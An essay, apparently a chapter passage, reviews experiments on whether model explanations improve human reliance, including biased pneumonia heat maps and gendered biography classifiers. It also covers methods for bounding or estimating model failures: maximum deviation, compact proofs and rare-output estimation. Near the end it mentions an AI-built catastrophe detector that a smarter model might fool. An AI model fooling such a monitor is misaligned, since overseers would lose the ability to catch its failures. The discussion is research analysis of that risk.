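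Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

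| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians did 2.3 points better when shown heat maps, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but probably not enough to undo the loss. Many clinicians still followed the model's predictions even though the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the body.

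*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which adding heat maps to a good model's predictions improved accuracy only slightly. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

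### Overriding unfair recommendations

Supporters of explanations also hope they will help people correct unfair decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked online participants to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. All participants received the same AI recommendations, which contained errors that followed gender stereotypes, such as labeling a female professor as a teacher.

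The researchers built two models to give identical recommendations, one using gendered words and the other using words relevant to the job. Some participants saw no explanation, while other groups saw LIME highlights of the words that had mattered most to one model or the other.

In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw the gendered words thought the model was less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words. But no group was more likely to override wrong recommendations than right ones, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

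The explanations did change which people were misclassified. Suppose participants change ten women from "teacher" to "professor", and five of them are professors. The number of errors stays the same, but five fewer professors and five more teachers are misclassified. In the experiment, highlighting gendered words led people to override stereotyped recommendations, which narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, because those explanations looked reasonable and people accepted the stereotyped errors.

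A fairness auditor could therefore get the right result for the wrong reason. The two models made the same mistakes, but people objected much more to one of them because of the words it used. As with the bank's postcodes, a model that avoids gendered words can still treat women unfairly.

People's objections also depend on what they already believe. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations could reveal that a particular input led a model to treat groups differently, but only to people who already thought using that input was unfair.

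### Better decisions and better reliance

An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice, and anyone who rejects it gives the opposite answer. The table shows how many of 100 decisions would be correct.

| How people use the advice | Model right in 80 cases | Model right in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Follow 75% of it, right or wrong | 65 | 45 |
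| Follow 90% of it, right or wrong | 74 | 42 |
| Follow 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong | 84 | 72 |

An explanation that moves people from the first row to the second leads to nine more correct decisions when the model is good, even though it teaches them nothing about which advice is wrong. When the model is bad, the same explanation leads to three fewer. In the last row, people mostly follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call "appropriate reliance". This is the only row in which people and the model together do better than a model that is right 80% of the time does alone.

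Many experiments report only how well people perform. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that people made better decisions in some experiments when they saw explanations, but that the explanations may just have convinced them to trust the AI blindly. Blind trust would be worse than no effect for someone using an explanation as a proxy for reliability, because they would also trust unreliable models more.

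### The pooled evidence

In their meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so people were often overriding or following the AI when they shouldn't have. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

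Schoeffer and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, from 2022, which found that explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy in most studies.

The newest evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, such as chatbots. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

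That could mean that a chatbot's prose is more useful than a heat map. It could also mean that explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is better than they are, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more when the AI alone outperformed them. They report no corresponding benefit from explanations when people using the AI are compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, a stricter test of whether people knew when to override the AI. But far fewer experiments allowed that comparison, because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone.

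Neither analysis can establish what explanations cause, because both compare experiments that differed in many other ways. The 2026 analysis also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Small experiments may also each miss a real difference. The pooled results make it unlikely that explanations routinely produce large gains, but particular explanations may still produce gains on particular tasks.

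### Why explanations often fail to help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think their participants had too much to read, so people studying a formula may not have noticed that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. The warning experiment supports this, because seeing the formula no longer hurt people's judgments once a message pointed out the odd combination. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and pricing ordinary apartments.

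Overload is a less convincing reason for the clinicians' results, since a heat map contains little to read. They may instead have struggled to work out what it meant. A clinician who saw a bright patch over the collarbone had to realise that bones reveal age and that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from age. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

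People may also think a model is competent merely because it comes with an explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that contained no information about the AI could produce as much trust as real ones. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a network that misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one. LIME's explanation highlighted the fretboard. They write that such an explanation "enhances trust" even though the answer is wrong, because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably. Even if that is a fair conclusion about the network, it is a bad reason to accept the answer.

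The apartment experiments give this theory little support. In the first, people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the two-input model shown with its formula than in the eight-input model shown without one, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. In the second, the difference in confidence was not significant.

Another cause is that readers often don't know the right answer, so they can't check the model's answer against it. If a program classifies 8,633 as not prime and gives the factors 89 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. A heat map over a lung does not let a doctor check whether the patient has pneumonia. In the husky study, by contrast, the students could see which animal was in the picture and knew that snow was not part of the animal.

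An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper fits this account. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that was right 73% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its every answer. When they identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an equally accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations are least likely to help people who are bad at the task, though they need the most help.

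### Whether developers and auditors would do better

Defenders of explanation can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong task. Participants used a model briefly to decide single cases, whereas the original argument is mainly about developers and auditors, who can examine a model at length before anyone uses it. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians for diagnoses, not whether a hospital should buy the model, and showed each clinician only three biased predictions. Orgad and colleagues add that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a map of important pixels may not show this.

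The apartment experiments contain a good example for defenders of transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed to find apartments that the model would price badly, and they did so by reading its formula, which put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. But seeing the same formula made it harder for users to correct the resulting mistake.

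Ribeiro and colleagues also asked online workers to improve the worse of their two text classifiers by deleting words that appeared in its explanations but looked irrelevant. After three rounds, about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the new websites. The workers had no expertise in machine learning, but they were examining the model, not using it to decide cases.

This reply is persuasive about what the experiments leave open, but it offers little evidence that specialists reliably judge models better with explanations. The closest evidence is the husky study, which used 27 students and one bad model. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, explanations alone lowered people's ratings of the faulty model only slightly, and the auditing games gave mixed results.

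The reply also leaves out some of the people who are supposed to use explanations. The University of Michigan says the US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to be as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning, and the EU AI Act also relies on human overseers. Clinicians and overseers decide single cases, often quickly, so the experiments apply directly to them, and the results are discouraging. A simpler aid, such as the warning about unusual apartments, may help them more, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases.

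## Whether an explanation can yield a bound on failure

A bank that finds nothing wrong with an explanation of its model may trust the model more, but it still doesn't know how often the model will fail. Testing gives an upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, but showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical number of trials. Understanding a model would be very useful if it also gave such a bound.

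The cautious method of Zhao and colleagues shows how much. Suppose assessors can defend 90% confidence that a model never fails at its task, but can say nothing about how bad it is otherwise. The model then passes 1,000 trials. If *u* is the chance that a faulty model would have passed them, then

*chance of passing another 1,000 = (0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)*

Even at the least favourable value of *u*, about 0.49, the answer is 97%. An observer who started with no opinion could claim only 50%. But the assessors need a basis for their 90%, and a reader's impression that an explanation looks sensible is weak evidence. Some researchers have therefore tried to calculate a number from the model itself.

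### The largest difference from a trusted model

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a new model with a reference model that people already consider safe, and look for the input on which the two differ most. If *f* is the new model, *f*₀ the reference and *C* the set of inputs to check, then

*maximum deviation = largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C*

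Here *D* measures the difference between two outputs, such as the gap between two probabilities. Wei and colleagues call *C* the certification set. It should contain every input the model might receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The reference could be a scoring system that doctors have used for decades, a model that experts have inspected, or one with a long record of use. For example, a company that retrains an approved medical device may have to show the American regulator that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one, and a small maximum deviation would be evidence of that.

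Suppose a bank trusts a decision tree that predicts a 30% chance of repayment for applicants with more than two late payments. For everyone else, it predicts 60% if they are using more than half of their available credit and 90% if they aren't. A new tree predicts 40% for anyone using more than 80% of their credit. For everyone else, it predicts 50% if they have more than four late payments and 85% if they don't. Each tree has three end points, so there are nine ways to pair an end point from the first tree with one from the second. Applicants can reach only six of these pairs, because the other three require contradictory facts, such as having both at most two late payments and more than four.

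| Late payments | Credit in use | Trusted tree | New tree | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Over 80% | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Five or more | 80% or less | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Three or four | 80% or less | 30% | 85% | 55 |
| Two or fewer | Over 80% | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Two or fewer | Over 50%, up to 80% | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Two or fewer | 50% or less | 90% | 85% | 5 |

The maximum deviation is 55 percentage points, for people with three or four late payments who are using at most 80% of their credit. Six subtractions cover every possible applicant, including kinds of people who don't appear in any test set.

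The calculation is easy because each tree sorts applicants into only a few groups. Additive models are similarly easy, because software can find the highest score such a model can give by adding up the highest point of each curve. With 23 inputs that each take ten values, it checks 230 values instead of 10²³ combinations. This method is no longer exact if the model also has terms for pairs of inputs, because two terms may peak at different values of the same input. The sum is then still an upper bound, but it may be higher than any score the model can give.

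A random forest combines many trees, so the number of combinations of end points can be enormous. Wei and colleagues use a search that keeps upper and lower limits on the largest difference and can stop early. They leave special methods for neural networks to future work. Without such a method, software can only try inputs, and it may miss the largest difference. The trees' simple structure helps the search and also makes the trees readable, but the search doesn't require anyone to read them.

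The maximum deviation depends heavily on the certification set and the reference. If the bank rejects everyone with more than two late payments before using either tree, it falls to 25 points. It also falls to 25 if the reference gives every applicant 60%, although the new tree hasn't changed. A fault that both models share doesn't show up at all. In the pneumonia project, logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, so using it as the reference would probably have hidden the problem. A limit on the deviation gives a limit on error only if people know how wrong the reference can be. If the trusted tree is never off by more than 10 points, the new one is never off by more than 65.

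Wei and colleagues don't treat a large deviation as proof of a fault. They compared an additive model with a decision tree on American mortgage data, treating the tree as one that experts had approved. The additive model's approval chances were furthest above the tree's for people whose debts exceeded 52% of their income, because it gave a lot of weight to their preapproval requests. An expert might side with the tree in this case. The additive model's approval chances were furthest below the tree's for some members of a group to which the tree gave a single approval chance of about 65%. These people had low incomes and wanted to borrow the full value of a cheap property, so an expert might prefer the additive model here. In another dataset, the search for deviations led to an odd dip in one curve that may have been an artefact. The method therefore seems more useful for finding cases that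 deserve attention than for certifying a model.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. They trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The copies were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are only 16,777,216 possible lists, so a computer can prove a copy's accuracy by running it on all of them and counting the mistakes, without any understanding of how it works. This quickly becomes impossible for longer lists, because with 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ of them.

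The researchers also worked out how the network does the task. It gives each number in the list a weight, and then mostly copies the number with the most weight. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by one. For the list 5, 20, 41, 43, the network gives 43 about 12 times the weight of 41, or 92% of the total weight. The list 42, 42, 42, 43 is harder, because 43 gets only just over half of the total weight.

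One of their shorter proofs uses the network's general structure to avoid checking every list. To cover the list 7, 20, 43, 12, it checks simpler lists that contain 43, end in 12 and fill any remaining places with copies of one number from the original. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. Even shorter proofs use the account of the weights, for example by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for them.

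| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of the weights | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder worst case | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that the proof can guarantee changes. Shorter proofs guarantee less because they must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

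The calculation uses the network's actual weights, so an unfaithful account leads to a weak guarantee but never to a false one, which is an important advantage over most explanations. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the strength of the guarantee also measures how faithful the account is. Among proofs that used the same simplified account of the weights, the guarantees tended to be stronger for copies of the network that fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations obtained by other methods.

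The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads the next one by 20 points, and 100 unexplained parts of the network can each move the lead by half a point in either direction. If their effects are random, they mostly cancel out and move the lead by about 5 points. But a proof has to cover the case where they all reduce the lead, by a total of 50 points, so it can't certify the answer. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, guarantees would be even harder to prove for larger networks.

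Testing gives a tighter bound than proof on this task. If a network made two mistakes on 3,000 random lists, a tester could be 95% confident that it was right at least 99.8% of the time. A proof would be most useful for failures too rare to test for, but a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows failure on almost one list in 20. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for estimates that hold in typical cases rather than in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, is pursuing that idea.

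### Estimating failures that sampling would miss

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a model produces an output too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They fed random sequences, such as English words or pieces of Python code, to language models with one, two and four layers, and estimated the chance that a model would choose a particular word or part of a word as its next output. The true chances, measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, so simple counting would nearly always have given zero.

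One of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's internal activity:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record the activity just before it becomes a score for each word.
2. Split each record into two parts: how far the activity points in a direction that favours the target word, and everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent.
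4. Count the share of combinations that would make the model output the target.

Suppose the target appears when the two parts add up to more than 10, and three runs give 6 + 1, 2 + 5 and 1 + 2. None qualifies, so counting gives an estimate of zero. But pairing each first part with each second part gives nine combinations, and one of them, 6 + 5, exceeds 10, so the estimate becomes 11%. In the same way, 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event. The estimate will be wrong if the parts are not independent, for example if the first is never large when the second is.

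This method performed better than simple sampling but worse than two methods that search for inputs likely to produce the target. Those methods correct for the search by giving less weight to the inputs it makes more likely. An input made 1,000 times more likely than usual, for example, counts for a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search, because a search can fail. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output would be practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the scrambling as random.

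Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using the known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They compared the unadjusted estimates on the same models and found that the search methods often gave zero for the rarest outputs, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

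Their own method divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, six steps that each have a 10% chance make a one-in-a-million event. The method starts with typical internal activity and moves it towards the target one step at a time, estimating the chance of each step. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low because it had assumed the wrong distribution of activity. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. None of these estimates is a bound, since nothing guarantees that the true chance is no higher.

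Researchers have also estimated how often rare behaviour occurs in complete answers. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues, who adjust a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the adjustment. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it gives a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour in large-scale use from smaller sets of test questions. Both methods are closer to what a developer needs, but they rely on sampling answers. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also don't require an account of the model's internals.

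The Alignment Research Center turned instead to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. They start with summary statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and use the weights to calculate how each layer changes them. In one test, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times rarer than that many samples could reliably detect. The method often took longer than sampling because nobody had optimised the code.

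These networks were untrained and had random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that training can make more complicated patterns important, and the method doesn't track those patterns. The method therefore can't yet estimate failures in a chatbot. The estimates from internal activity by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu do cover trained language models, but only those with at most four layers.

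Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what success would look like, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately with about three million runs in total. The organisation wants an algorithm to use such structure through an explanation that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. It doesn't expect a person to find the structure by reading the network. If that works, an explanation could be good evidence of reliability without making the model transparent to anyone.

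### What the number leaves out

A proof or an estimate applies only to a property that someone has stated. Gross and colleagues could state theirs completely because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest. In a correct proof that the pneumonia network predicted deaths accurately from hospital records, the asthma pattern could still have counted in the network's favour. Proofs and estimates therefore do not remove the incompleteness that led people to ask for explanations.

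Wu and Hilton suggest defining vaguer properties by having another model judge the output. For example, "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This makes the property definite, but the estimate then concerns what GPT-4 calls a bug. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly imagines a "catastrophe detector" made from several AI models, and admits that a smarter model might fool it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, calls what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's programme.

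A guarantee also has to specify which inputs it covers. In about 6% of random lists of four numbers, the second-largest number is exactly one below the largest. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy over all lists would allow the network to fail on more than three-quarters of these. A customer who mostly sent such lists could see it fail most of the time without the guarantee being false. For a chatbot, nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people will ask. The same researcher thinks developers could learn it from samples, since the questions, unlike the model, have not been through training that might make them look safe. He says the organisation has spent very little time on the problem.

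Maximum deviation doesn't require anyone to specify how common each input is, and it can partly accommodate standards that nobody has written down. The mortgage comparison identified particular applicants for an expert to examine, and she could object to how a model treated them even without a complete definition of fair lending. But she would see only the cases where the two models disagreed.
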